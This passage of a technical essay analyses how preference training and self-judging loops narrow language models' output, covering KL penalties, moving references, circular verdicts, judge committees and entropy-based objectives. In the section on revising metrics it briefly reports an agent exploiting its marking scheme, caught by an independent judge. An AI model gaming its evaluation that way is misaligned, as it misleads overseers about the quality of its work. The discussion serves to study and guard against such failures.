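Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a simpler loop in which a model produces several candidates, someone picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. For example, an image generator offers four pictures and the user enlarges one. This loop has no KL penalty and never trains on the rejected candidates.

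When the number of candidates is very large, $t$ rounds provably have the same result as one KL-penalised round with penalty strength $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds are thus equivalent to one round with $\beta = 0.1$. Fewer candidates slow the process. With two, the share of lists would take about 20 rounds to reach 88%, rather than ten.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the loop ends with only the highest-reward answers, in the same proportions to one another as in the original model. If lists and paragraphs earned exactly the same reward, the balance between them would stay the same. This differs from the earlier example of methods A and B, where training on correctness favoured the more common method although both always worked. The KL-penalised solution does not favour the more common of two equally good answers, but a training procedure that only approaches that solution may.

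Exact ties are unlikely when a language model supplies the reward, and the reward can favour one group indirectly. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model on small pictures from ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500 for further training, favouring images that a separate classifier could identify with confidence. The reward didn't depend on an image's class, yet the classes became increasingly unequal in size, presumably because some are easier to identify than others. A judge that rewards clear answers could favour lists in the same way. When real images supplied two thirds of the training weight, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

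These results assume that a model learns only from its own output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* considers several models that also train on each other's output. In that setting, selecting the answers people prefer from one model can improve its alignment with human preferences less than it would if the model trained only on its own output, and can even reduce that alignment in the long run. The formula for a single loop therefore can't be used to predict what happens when many developers train on a shared pool of generated text.

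### Moving the reference part of the way

Developers can also let the reference follow the current model only partly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse references of the form

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original reference. With $\alpha$ at 0 the reference is fixed, and with $\alpha$ at 1 it is always the latest model. They study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO in which an answer's reward is its average win rate, and find similar behaviour for DPO.

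When $\alpha$ is 1 and the answers have a consistent ranking, they prove that the best answer eventually takes all the probability, so the entropy falls to zero. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the model settles before that point. In the list example, under the DPO formula, the log-odds of a list settle at $1/(1-\alpha)$ times their value after one round. The probability of a list therefore ends at 60% when $\alpha$ is 0.5, 88% when it is 0.9 and 98% when it is 0.95. A reference that is mostly the current model gives only modest protection against collapse.

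Chen and colleagues add that a more diverse reference model can't fundamentally prevent concentration, because the influence of a static source is diluted over the rounds. This claim seems too strong when $\alpha$ is below 1. In their update rule, the final odds equal the original reference's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the win rates and the training settings. The original reference's influence is therefore not diluted, so the benefit of an even reference, or the harm of a lopsided one, would last.

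They also identify a second source of growth, the choice of answers to compare. Suppose lists beat paragraphs 55% of the time, and both beat one-line answers about 95% of the time. If 90% of the model's answers are one-liners, lists and paragraphs both win most of their comparisons, and their average win rates differ by only about 1.3 points. Once the one-liners are gone, the difference is 5 points. An IPO loop that compares the current model's own answers would therefore favour lists over paragraphs more strongly as the weakest answers disappear. DPO doesn't have this problem if the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but it can if they don't.

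To test the theory, Chen and colleagues ran the update rule on human ratings from NVIDIA's public HelpSteer dataset. They built 4,924 sets of four answers with a consistent ranking and applied the rule 3,000 times to each. Stronger updates, or a reference closer to the current model, pushed the final entropy towards zero. Because these calculations used fixed sets of four answers and did not train a language model, they confirm how the rule behaves but don't show how quickly a real model would narrow.

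### When the model's own confidence is the reward

So far the judge's preference has stayed the same. In self-evaluation, it can change with the model. Fu and colleagues study an extreme case in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it, and the current model is also the reference. Substituting this reward into the formula with β at 1 gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^2$$

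After $t$ rounds, the probabilities are proportional to the original ones raised to the power $2^t$. The exponent doubles each round, whereas with a steady judge it grows by the same amount each round. Fu and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty in one equation and for its inverse in another, but the probabilities are squared either way when β is 1. The table compares the three loops. The first two start from an even split and use a judge that prefers lists 55 to 45. The third has no outside preference and starts from a model that already writes lists 55% of the time.

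| Rounds | Fixed reference | Latest model as reference | Own log-probability as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 55% | 65% | 83% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 55% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The last column treats "list" and "paragraph" as two single answers. When each stands for many texts, squaring also increases the share of whichever format is more formulaic. Suppose a model writes lists and paragraphs equally often, but has 100 equally likely ways to word a list and 1,000 equally likely ways to word a paragraph. Each list is then ten times as probable as each paragraph. After one squaring, 91% of the answers are lists, although the model had no preference between the two formats. This calculation follows directly from the reward in Fu and colleagues' paper, though the paper doesn't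 include it.

Fu and colleagues present their results as an explanation of why self-rewarding works and a theoretical safeguard against model collapse. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on how often the final model assigns its most likely answer a probability below a chosen level, such as 90%. The bound tightens with more training examples per round, and the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

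However, the theorem doesn't require the most likely answer to be correct or to be one that people prefer. A model that gives everyone the same wrong answer with near certainty would satisfy it. The growing certainty is useful for questions with one right answer that the model already tends to favour, but when a user asks for a joke, the theorem comes close to guaranteeing collapse. The theorem also assumes a minimum level of confidence in every round, so part of the stability is assumed rather than proved.

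The original self-rewarding method is less extreme because its model writes a mark out of five instead of using its own log-probability. How fast it concentrates depends on how much retraining changes those marks. If the judge's preferences stay constant, the second column of percentages is the better guide. If the judge marks lists higher as the model writes more of them, the share of lists will grow faster than that column shows.

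### Experiments that continue or restart

Roe and colleagues compared continuing from the latest model with restarting from the original. They used DPO to give small language models one of four traits: superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, misalignment, or a cynical view of human nature. In each later cycle, the winning answers came from the latest model and the losing answers from the initial one. GPT-4o-mini then scored how strongly the answers to 12 questions showed the trait.

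The optimistic and mystical traits generally grew when each cycle continued from the previous model, reaching an extreme in some runs, but mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even there the score stopped rising after the second cycle. The formula predicts this difference between a moving reference and a fixed one.

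The experiment can't show that the reference model was the cause, though. Roe and colleagues used the same checkpoint as the starting point and the reference in each cycle, so both changed together. A further test could continue training from the latest parameters while keeping the initial model as the reference.

The experiment also had no judge whose preferences could change. The latest model's answers always won, which represents users who consistently prefer whatever is newest. A real judge might stop preferring a trait once it became excessive. In most runs, the models' coherence scores stayed fairly high while their sentences became much shorter, so a developer who relied on those scores could miss the change. Output spread would also have been a poor warning sign, because the branching factor initially rose.

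Roe and colleagues also tested imitation without preference training. Each new model started from the initial model and learned to imitate its predecessor's answers. Traits usually stayed constant or faded instead of growing, and what growth there was proved fragile. Superstitious optimism grew strongly in one case, but none of ten repetitions with new random seeds reproduced this. When models learned from documents instead of answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. These results fit the theory, since imitation without selection does not push traits in a consistent direction.

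Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, did find that bias grew under imitation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to continue news articles and used a classifier to measure the share of its continuations that leaned politically right. Over three rounds of training on its own text, that share rose from 55.9% to 71.4%. Some increase was expected, because they also reduced the proportion of left-leaning articles each round. But when they trained on real articles in the same changing proportions, the share rose only to 59.8%, which suggests that the model's own text caused most of the increase.

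Restarting from the base model each round reduced the increase but didn't remove it. The share ended at 64.9% with generated text and 60.9% with real articles. Imitation can therefore strengthen a lean in some settings. The classifier scored only one deterministic continuation of each article, so a small change in the model's probabilities could have produced a larger change in the score.

### Losing the alternatives

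Retraining can also stop a changed prompt from producing a different kind of answer, which remains possible in Liu's loop. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of everyday value disagreements, such as individual choice versus the interests of the group. Each question described a decision and offered two reasonable actions, one for each side.

When trained to imitate answers from one side, the models soon chose that side on nearly all held-out questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when prompted to. A weaker KL penalty made this decline larger under both RLHF and DPO.

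The models mostly weren't refusing to give the other side's answer. When Dierking and colleagues asked them to identify that answer, they usually failed on the same questions. The alternatives weren't permanently lost, because a little training on such identification questions raised Llama 3.1's ability to both identify and give the other side's answers from near zero to over 90%. The model mostly kept its new default after this training.

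Dierking and colleagues used a fixed training signal and no self-judging loop, so they didn't test how a loop would create such one-sided pressure. They do show what might happen if a loop did create it. A developer who noticed the model writing too many lists might ask the retrained model for paragraphs to use in the next round, and find that it no longer wrote good ones.

As one type of answer becomes rare, the judge's verdicts also provide less evidence about it. When 98% of a model's answers are lists, only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs contain both a list and a paragraph. Few verdicts can then increase the share of lists further or bring paragraphs back, even if the judge's preference has changed.

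In their work on temporal self-rewarding, Wang and colleagues observed a similar stall. Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in quality between winning and losing answers shrank to a ninth of its original size, as measured by GPT-4o-mini. The answers in each pair also became more alike in the model's internal representations. The direction of a DPO update comes from the difference

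$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, and each term gives the change in parameters that would make that answer more likely. As the two answers become alike, the terms cancel and the model stops learning.

Wang and colleagues kept the winning and losing answers distinct by taking the losing answer from the initial model whenever its worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. They also used a temporary, further-trained model to supply better winning answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference system, these changes raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

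The method may also increase collapse. Roe and colleagues, too, paired recent winners with losers from the initial model, and traits grew under that pairing. Each new round then pushes the model further from where it started, whether winners and losers differ in quality or only in style. The higher win rate doesn't show which of the two the model learned, because a win rate doesn't measure variety.

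### When ranking improves and writing fails

Preference training can also destroy variety regardless of what the judge prefers. DPO and similar methods depend only on the gap between the scores of the winning and losing answers, so training does little to correct a change that lowers both scores equally.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that such a change can build up until a model repeats a single token. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. On 600 new lists, the trained model ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, 96% of its samples degenerated, mostly into repetitions of the meaningless string "textt". The same kind of collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models.

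A shift in the model's internal state caused the collapse. The shift was nearly the same for every position, prompt and response. It lowered the scores of winning and losing responses by similar amounts, so the ranking barely changed, but it also raised the probability of one token. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model. The copy collapsed in the same way, while random shifts of the same size did not cause this collapse.

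Li and colleagues' main experiments scored responses by average log-probability per token and used no reference model. Standard DPO also produced a shift, but no collapse, even with three times the usual amount of training. The reference model doesn't seem to be the reason, because adding one to the per-token method didn't prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method pushes the scores apart, since standard DPO stops at a much smaller gap per token. Adding an imitation term, the remedy that lengthened the answers in Qian's study, didn't prevent the collapse either.

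This shows that the objective alone can make a model's output collapse, even when the preference data are fixed and sensible. It isn't preference collapse in the sense of a judge's taste taking over, since nobody preferred "textt". Developers who retrain on verdicts therefore need to check what the model writes as well as how well it ranks responses. In 17 runs on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the models that ranked new responses best tended to write answers that two independent reward models scored lower.

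### Verdicts that go round in a circle

The calculations above assume that a judge's preferences form a consistent order, but they may not when the judge weighs several criteria. Suppose three answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on tone, and C, A, B on layout. A judge that picks whichever answer is better on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) describes such inconsistent preferences as common when language models judge answers on several criteria.

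Liu's loop can't reveal circular preferences because it compares every strategy only with the baseline. A reward model can't represent them either, since it would have to reward A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this as a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model and any similar scoring system.

Training may never settle if the model's judgements form a cycle in which C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B. When the model mostly writes A, C wins most of its comparisons and becomes more common. That favours B, which in turn favours A. Chen and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the three is unstable if each answer beats the next by the same margin and the latest model always serves as the reference.

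Their formula also gives the speed of the cycling. Suppose each answer beats the next 60% of the time and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1. After a small disturbance, the favourite completes a full cycle in about 12 rounds, and the swings become about 5.6 times as large with each cycle. A developer who checked the model only once might mistake the current favourite for a lasting preference. If the reference were less than about 82% of the way towards the current model ($\alpha$ below 0.82), the swings would die out.

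Chen and colleagues also saw oscillations in calculations with HelpSteer ratings, using 118 sets of answers with circular preferences. That number is little evidence of how often people's preferences are circular, because the researchers decided each comparison between two answers by a rated quality chosen at random. This can create circles even if each quality has a consistent ranking.

Nash learning from human feedback handles circular preferences by treating training as a game between two models. Each model writes an answer, and wins if the judge prefers it to the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can win more often by changing its choices alone. If one model always wrote A, the other could win 60% of the time by writing C. Against an equal mixture of all three answers, every answer wins half the time, so the mixture is the equilibrium. *Stackelberg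 Learning from Human Feedback* notes that whenever no answer is preferred to each of the others by a majority, the equilibrium must be a mixture, even without a KL penalty.

Whether training reaches that mixture depends on the update rule. Using the latest model as the reference amounts to the multiplicative weights algorithm, which tends to circle the equilibrium. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study an "optimistic" version, which also adjusts for how the win rates have just changed. They prove that the final model itself approaches the equilibrium, provided that an equilibrium exists in which every answer has some probability. Their experiments with simple tables of probabilities and with neural networks support the result.

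The mixture doesn't necessarily reflect what people want. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A only 60% of the time. The equilibrium then uses C for two thirds of its answers and A and B for a sixth each, although C beats A only narrowly and loses to B by the same margin. C gets the largest share because only C beats A more often than it loses to it.

A Nash equilibrium also fails to preserve variety when the preferences are consistent. If the judge prefers lists to paragraphs 55% of the time, a model can always improve its chances of being preferred by writing more lists, so without a penalty the equilibrium is to write only lists.

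## What reduces collapse, and at what cost

Each remedy for collapse addresses a particular cause. Smaller steps reduce the effect of chance but don't correct a judge's bias. Even a perfect judge can't prevent collapse if the training objective exaggerates small preferences. Many remedies also slow learning, and an agent that never updates its weights has a PCI of zero, so a fall in concentration isn't a success in itself.

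### Smaller steps, ties and higher floors

Halving both steps in the additive rule, to 0.04 for a win and 0.02 for a loss, lowers the PCI that a coin-flip judge produces in 30 rounds from about 1.0 to 0.53. It also halves the speed at which a better strategy gains weight. Over 60 rounds, the agent learns as much as it did before, but with twice as many model calls. The coin-flip judge's PCI is then 0.74, so the weights still move less at random than they did with the original steps.

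Averaging several verdicts before each update has a similar effect. With four verdicts per update, the chance PCI after 30 updates is about 0.6, but judging takes four times the compute. Taking a majority vote and then moving a full step wouldn't help, because the majority of three random verdicts is as random as a single one.

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu varied the step size between 0.01 and 0.2 and calculated how strongly a group of agents would influence one another. The measure, which is 1 when there is no influence, ranged from 1.07 to 2.34. Much of a judge's apparent influence can therefore depend on a setting the experimenter chose.

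Letting the judge declare a tie removes random movement without slowing real learning, provided it does so when it would otherwise guess. If it would have guessed in 60% of rounds and those rounds now change nothing, a strategy's real lead has the same average effect as before. But with unequal steps, where a win counts for more than a loss, a strategy that wins half its comparisons and loses the rest gains a little each time the agent picks it, whereas a strategy that always ties gains nothing. Steps of 0.08 for a win and 0.069 for a loss would remove this difference.

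A higher minimum weight, or floor, lets a strategy recover after bad luck. If the code keeps all eleven weights at 0.02 or above, the favourite can't exceed 80%, and the agent draws each of the others at least once in 50 rounds on average. The floor also lowers accuracy somewhat. The agent that does long multiplication, whose methods are right 98% or 70% of the time, can't exceed 92.4% accuracy with this floor. Lower floors have little effect. In Liu's simulations with five strategies, the favourite ended with 85.7% of the weight with a floor of 0.01 and 86.1% without one, and only a floor of 0.05 made a noticeable difference.

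### Weighting each update by the judge's confidence

In *Calibrating the Evaluator*, Liu asks the judge for the probability $c$ that the drawn strategy's answer is better, and changes that strategy's weight by

$$0.08\,(2c-1)$$

A judge that is certain moves the weight by 0.08 in either direction, and a judge that answers 0.5 doesn't move it. Over five runs, the results were:

| Measure | Usual updates | Confidence-weighted | Reduction |
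|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, text to visual | 0.924 | 0.744 | 20% |
| Coupling, visual to text | 1.580 | 0.806 | 49% |
| JSD, text to visual | 0.196 | 0.108 | 45% |
| JSD, visual to text | 0.341 | 0.113 | 67% |

The paper is inconsistent about these results. Its abstract gives the reduction in coupling as 20 to 49%, but its discussion gives 23 to 31%, and it names two different pairs of models. It also writes the usual rule as a multiplication and the new one as an addition, but the comparison makes sense only if both are additions.

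Smaller steps alone could explain the improvement. Liu reports average confidences of 0.58 and 0.64 in the two directions, with spreads of 0.14 and 0.12. If these spreads are standard deviations of single replies, a typical step was between 0.026 and 0.030, less than half the usual size. With steps that small, a judge with no preference between strategies would produce a coupling coefficient of about 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 1.21 under the usual rule. Liu's coefficients, averaged over both directions, are 0.78 with the smaller steps and 1.25 under the usual rule.

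This also undermines Liu's suggestion that the remaining 0.8 may be the judge's "true coupling floor", meaning the distortion that its real preferences cause. Random steps of that size would also leave about 0.8.

Liu ran a control in which wins and losses both counted for 0.06, and the confidence-weighted coefficients were still 14% and 21% lower. That control removes the difference between wins and losses, but its steps are about twice as large as the confidence-weighted ones. A better control would keep the direction of each verdict but take the step size from another round picked at random, so that the steps would be just as small but their size would carry no information about the comparison. The test should also include a strategy known to be better, to check that the agent still finds it.

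Confidence weighting has a sound rationale. Suppose a judge is 55% confident that one strategy's answers beat the baseline's, and 50% confident that the others' do. If it had to name a winner, it might choose that strategy every time. The strategy would then gain weight over one that wins half the time about seven times as fast as it would under confidence weighting. But even with confidence weighting, the strategy with the highest average confidence eventually takes over.

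Liu's calibration step can't correct a bias in the judge either. It adjusts the judge's stated confidence using the ten most recent pairs of confidence and outcome. The tasks have no answer key and nobody rated the answers, so the outcomes presumably came from the judge itself, in which case a judge that always favours lists would appear perfectly calibrated.

### Making the comparison fairer

Hiding the strategies' names has no downside and prevents the judge from choosing by label. Showing each pair in both orders takes four calls per round instead of three. If the two verdicts disagree, the agent can treat the round as a tie. How much data this loses depends on the judge. Qian's judge gave conflicting verdicts on about 20% of pairs, but Llama-3.2-3B would do so on nearly all pairs of similar quality.

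Length is harder to control. Matching lengths within pairs didn't stop Qian's model from becoming too brief, though the imitation term helped. Cutting every answer to the same length can also remove the part that makes a strategy useful. Liu capped answers at 500 characters in one set of confidence-weighted runs and got coefficients of 0.768 and 0.821, again close to chance.

### Committees of judges

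Liu tested a committee by having one, two or three copies of DeepSeek-chat judge the same agent. The first copy was instructed to favour structured answers, the second had neutral instructions and the third was instructed to favour evidence. A majority vote decided each comparison, and a coin flip broke ties. Over four runs, three judges reduced the shift in the agent's weights by an average of 68.9% compared with the first judge alone. Liu attributes the reduction to averaging rather than to differences between the judges, because their preferences were nearly identical.

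But a majority vote doesn't average out a preference that the judges share. If their verdicts are independent, it makes the preference stronger:

| How often each judge prefers lists | How often the majority does |
|---|---|
| 55%, 55%, 55% | 57.5% |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 64.8% |
| 60%, 60%, 40% | 55.2% |
| 60%, 50%, 40% | 50.0% |

If three judges always agree, the committee gives the same judgements as one judge but uses three times the compute. One member's bias cancels only when other members are biased in the opposite direction.

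The size of the reduction is therefore puzzling. In the run for which Liu gives full figures, the shift was 0.264 with one judge, 0.121 with two and 0.073 with three. The two judges disagreed in only about 12% of comparisons, and a coin flip would have upheld the first judge in half of those, so adding the second judge changed about 6% of the verdicts. That is too few to halve the shift except by luck. With three judges, coin flips under the printed rule would produce a shift of roughly 0.15, about twice the reported figure.

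The reduction was similar in four runs, so it is unlikely to be luck, but something other than voting may have caused it, such as votes that failed to register. The experiment also changed the number of judges and their instructions at the same time, so three copies of the first judge would have been a better comparison.

Liu's evidence that the judges were nearly identical is weak too. It consists of cosine similarities of 0.966 to 0.993 between the weights that each judge's preferences produced. Each judge's weights were so close to equal to one another that the similarity would be high whatever the preferences were. The judges favouring structure and evidence would have had a similarity of 0.87 even if their preferences had been exactly opposite.

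Liu also recommends giving judges different roles. When GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude judged one another's answers, the average coefficient was 0.247 with the same neutral instructions for all three and 0.151 with different instructions for each. Liu reports a 63.5% effect, but calculates it by dividing the difference by the smaller figure; the coefficient fell by 39%. The neutral condition had only one run.

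Judges from different model families are more promising if their mistakes differ. In the *LLMs as a Jury* experiment, training a model on mathematics with votes from other models worked almost as well as training it with the true answers. The benefit is less certain for style, because models from different companies may share a preference for tidy, structured text. Before using a committee, a developer can measure each judge's win rates for the strategies to check that the judges favour different ones.

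### Asking the judge narrower questions

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority of the five choices. The idea is that a judge asked only which answer is more accurate should find it harder to reward a familiar style.

A longer judging procedure reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four models with a strong bias towards their own answers. Self-preference fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average fall in the other three was only about 10 to 20%, depending on how the overall average was calculated. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a single verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The longer procedure left the judges about as good at recognising clearly better answers, but it costs more to run.

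The paper describes the ordinary method first as a single-letter verdict and elsewhere as separate scores out of ten, so it is unclear what baseline the improvement is measured against. Yang and colleagues also didn't train an agent on the new verdicts. If a preference for lists influences all five choices, taking the majority will strengthen it.

Choosing another judge may be simpler. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Grok-4-Fast showed almost no self-preference and picked the clearly better answer 82% and 85% of the time. A developer would need to check both self-preference and accuracy, because Llama-3.2-3B was equally neutral but right only 51% of the time.

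### Judges that report how opinion divides

A judge that names one winner hides whether people would split 51 to 49 or 95 to 5. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the share of people who would prefer one answer. In their most successful method, the judge gives a probability $p$, and a single vote $y$, which is 1 or 0, determines its reward:

$$1-(p-y)^2$$

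This reward favours honest probabilities. If 70% of voters prefer the answer, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.70.

Training reduced the error, measured as the average squared difference from the share in ten votes, by 18 to 51%. It also made the judges more consistent when the answers swapped places. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, gave consistent verdicts on 90% of pairs after training, up from 50%. For the same total number of votes, training on one vote for each of 50,000 prompts worked better than ten votes for each of 5,000.

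Collecting that many votes from people would be expensive, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash vote as randomly chosen personas. The judges therefore learned a simulated spread of opinion. On 1,000 separate comparisons labelled by people, the trained Gemma-2-9B agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but agreement with the majority doesn't test whether the model predicts how people's votes split.

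Temperature scaling, which adjusts a judge's existing probabilities with a single fitted number, achieved part of the gain from full training with less compute. Gemma's error was 0.084 with temperature scaling, compared with 0.076 after full training, and Qwen's was 0.117, compared with 0.089.

Even an accurate judge of opinion doesn't prevent collapse if the agent always moves towards the more popular answer.

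### Revising the metric along with the agent

An agent trained against a fixed judge has time to find the judge's weaknesses. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) revise the metric while the agent revises its skills. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. A search process adds, changes and removes detectors so that the metric agrees with ten reference items. A separate reference set, which the search never uses, serves as a check.

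On programming, database queries and report writing, agents trained this way improved 88 to 110% as much as they did with true answers or the best available marking scheme. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the metric degenerated until it distinguished nothing.

Ten items provide little protection without the separate check. If each item had a yes-or-no label, a useless detector would match all ten about once in 1,000 tries, and a long search involves many tries.

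In the report-writing task, the agent did learn to exploit the marking scheme, and an independent judge detected this. Adding one detector fixed the problem, after which a judge preferred the new reports to the original agent's in 77% of the pairs it could decide. The method therefore depends on someone maintaining the reference items and running outside checks. *Autorubric* (2026) used a similar check. It improved an agent's written instructions using feedback from one model, and a second model also scored the resulting work higher, at 0.74 instead of 0.58. Instructions curated by experts scored 0.78.

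These checks are aimed at reward hacking. An agent that wrote excellent reports to a single template would pass them.

### An objective that matches the split

When the objective itself causes collapse, better verdicts aren't enough. Keeping the reference model fixed or restarting each round from the initial model limits the growth, but the result still depends on that model's own preferences. Xiao and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. For options with probabilities $\pi_i$ and rewards $r_i$, training maximises

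$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i - \ln \pi_i)$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another can't help, so the derivative $r_i - \ln \pi_i - 1$ must be the same for every option. This gives

$$\pi_i \propto e^{r_i}, \qquad \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} = e^{r_A-r_B}$$

The right-hand side is again the odds that people prefer A to B. If 70% prefer apples to oranges, the trained model picks apples 70% of the time, however often it picked them before training. With the KL penalty, a model that started at 10% would reach only 21%.

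Xiao and colleagues also show that this is essentially the only bonus that works. Suppose the bonus is some function $R(\pi_i)$ of the option's probability. The derivative is then $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$, and the target requires $r_i$ to equal $\ln \pi_i$ plus a constant. So $\pi R(\pi)$ must have the derivative $-\ln \pi$ plus a constant, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

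The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same amount whatever the probabilities are, so they don't affect the result. The strength of the bonus does affect it, and at half strength a 70-to-30 preference becomes 84 to 16.

The target also stays the same when training is repeated. If a judge prefers lists 55 to 45, the share of lists stays at 55% after any number of rounds. Even a model rewarded with its own log-probability would remain unchanged, whereas KL-penalised training would square its probabilities each round. These results follow from the formula and assume that training reaches the exact solution.

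### Why entropy is harder to use with text

The formula treats every possible text as a separate option, and most possible texts are gibberish. A string of 100 tokens drawn uniformly at random from OPT-1.3B's vocabulary of 50,272 gets an entropy bonus of about 1,080. Fluent text of the same length with a perplexity of 7 gets about 195, so its reward would have to be about 885 higher to offset the gap. When Xiao and colleagues used the formula unmodified, OPT-1.3B's perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF, and its sentences no longer read naturally.

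They therefore applied the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability was above a threshold, and kept a KL penalty elsewhere. To test this, they drew pairs of answers and compared the trained model's relative probabilities with the reward model's preferences. A divergence of zero would be a perfect match. The average fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

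For Llama-2-7B, the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. These values are probably per token, since they are too small for whole answers. Multiplying them by the average length gives about 113 and 201 per answer, so much of the model's entropy bonus may have come from writing longer answers.

The extra length may also make the main result look better than it is. Several settings produced answers of exactly 256 tokens on average, which suggests a limit at that length. If nearly all answers reach the limit, the two answers in a pair have the same length, which by itself makes their probabilities differ less. A comparison at equal lengths would show how much of the improvement remains.

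An agent can match preferences between individual texts perfectly and still get the balance between formats wrong. In the earlier example, there are 100 ways to word a list and 1,000 ways to word a paragraph, so if all the texts were equally good, the entropy bonus would lead the agent to write paragraphs 91% of the time.

### Matching stances and keeping several models

Stance-distribution matching avoids this problem by counting stances instead of texts. A classifier sorts the model's answers by stance, and training pushes each stance's share towards a chosen target. Training can, for example, give each answer a reward of $\ln(t_s/q_s)$, where $t_s$ is the target share of its stance and $q_s$ is the model's current share. If the target is 70% apples and 30% oranges, and the model favours apples 90% of the time and oranges 10%, an answer favouring apples gets −0.25 and one favouring oranges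 gets 1.10. Both rewards reach zero when the model's shares match the targets.

The method needs a reliable classifier, a target for each kind of question and many answers to estimate how often the model takes each stance. With ten answers, the estimate for a stance that the model takes 30% of the time has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Someone also has to decide whose opinions set the target, which should apply only when the prompt leaves the choice open.

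Population methods such as EvoPref (2026) preserve variety by keeping several models instead of one. One model might write lists while another writes plain paragraphs. Developers can maintain this variety by comparing each model only with similar ones and keeping the best of each group. If they kept the models with the highest scores overall, descendants of one winner would soon fill the population.

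Training and storing ten models can cost up to ten times as much as one. The system must also choose which model answers, and if it always chooses the one the judge rates highest, users will see no more variety than before.

### When variety lowers accuracy

Forcing an agent to vary its methods is a mistake when one method is best. Suppose the long-multiplication agent earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its objective includes the full entropy bonus. The reliable method earns only 0.28 more on average than each of the others, so with eleven methods the agent would use it about 12% of the time. Its accuracy would be 73%, compared with 98% if it always used the best method. Xiao and colleagues therefore call for matching people's preferences only on prompts with no single correct answer.

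A developer who doesn't know in advance whether one method is best can limit the loss of accuracy by having the agent use the other methods on a small, fixed share of tasks. At 5%, the multiplication agent would lose 1.4 percentage points of accuracy but keep collecting evidence about the alternatives.
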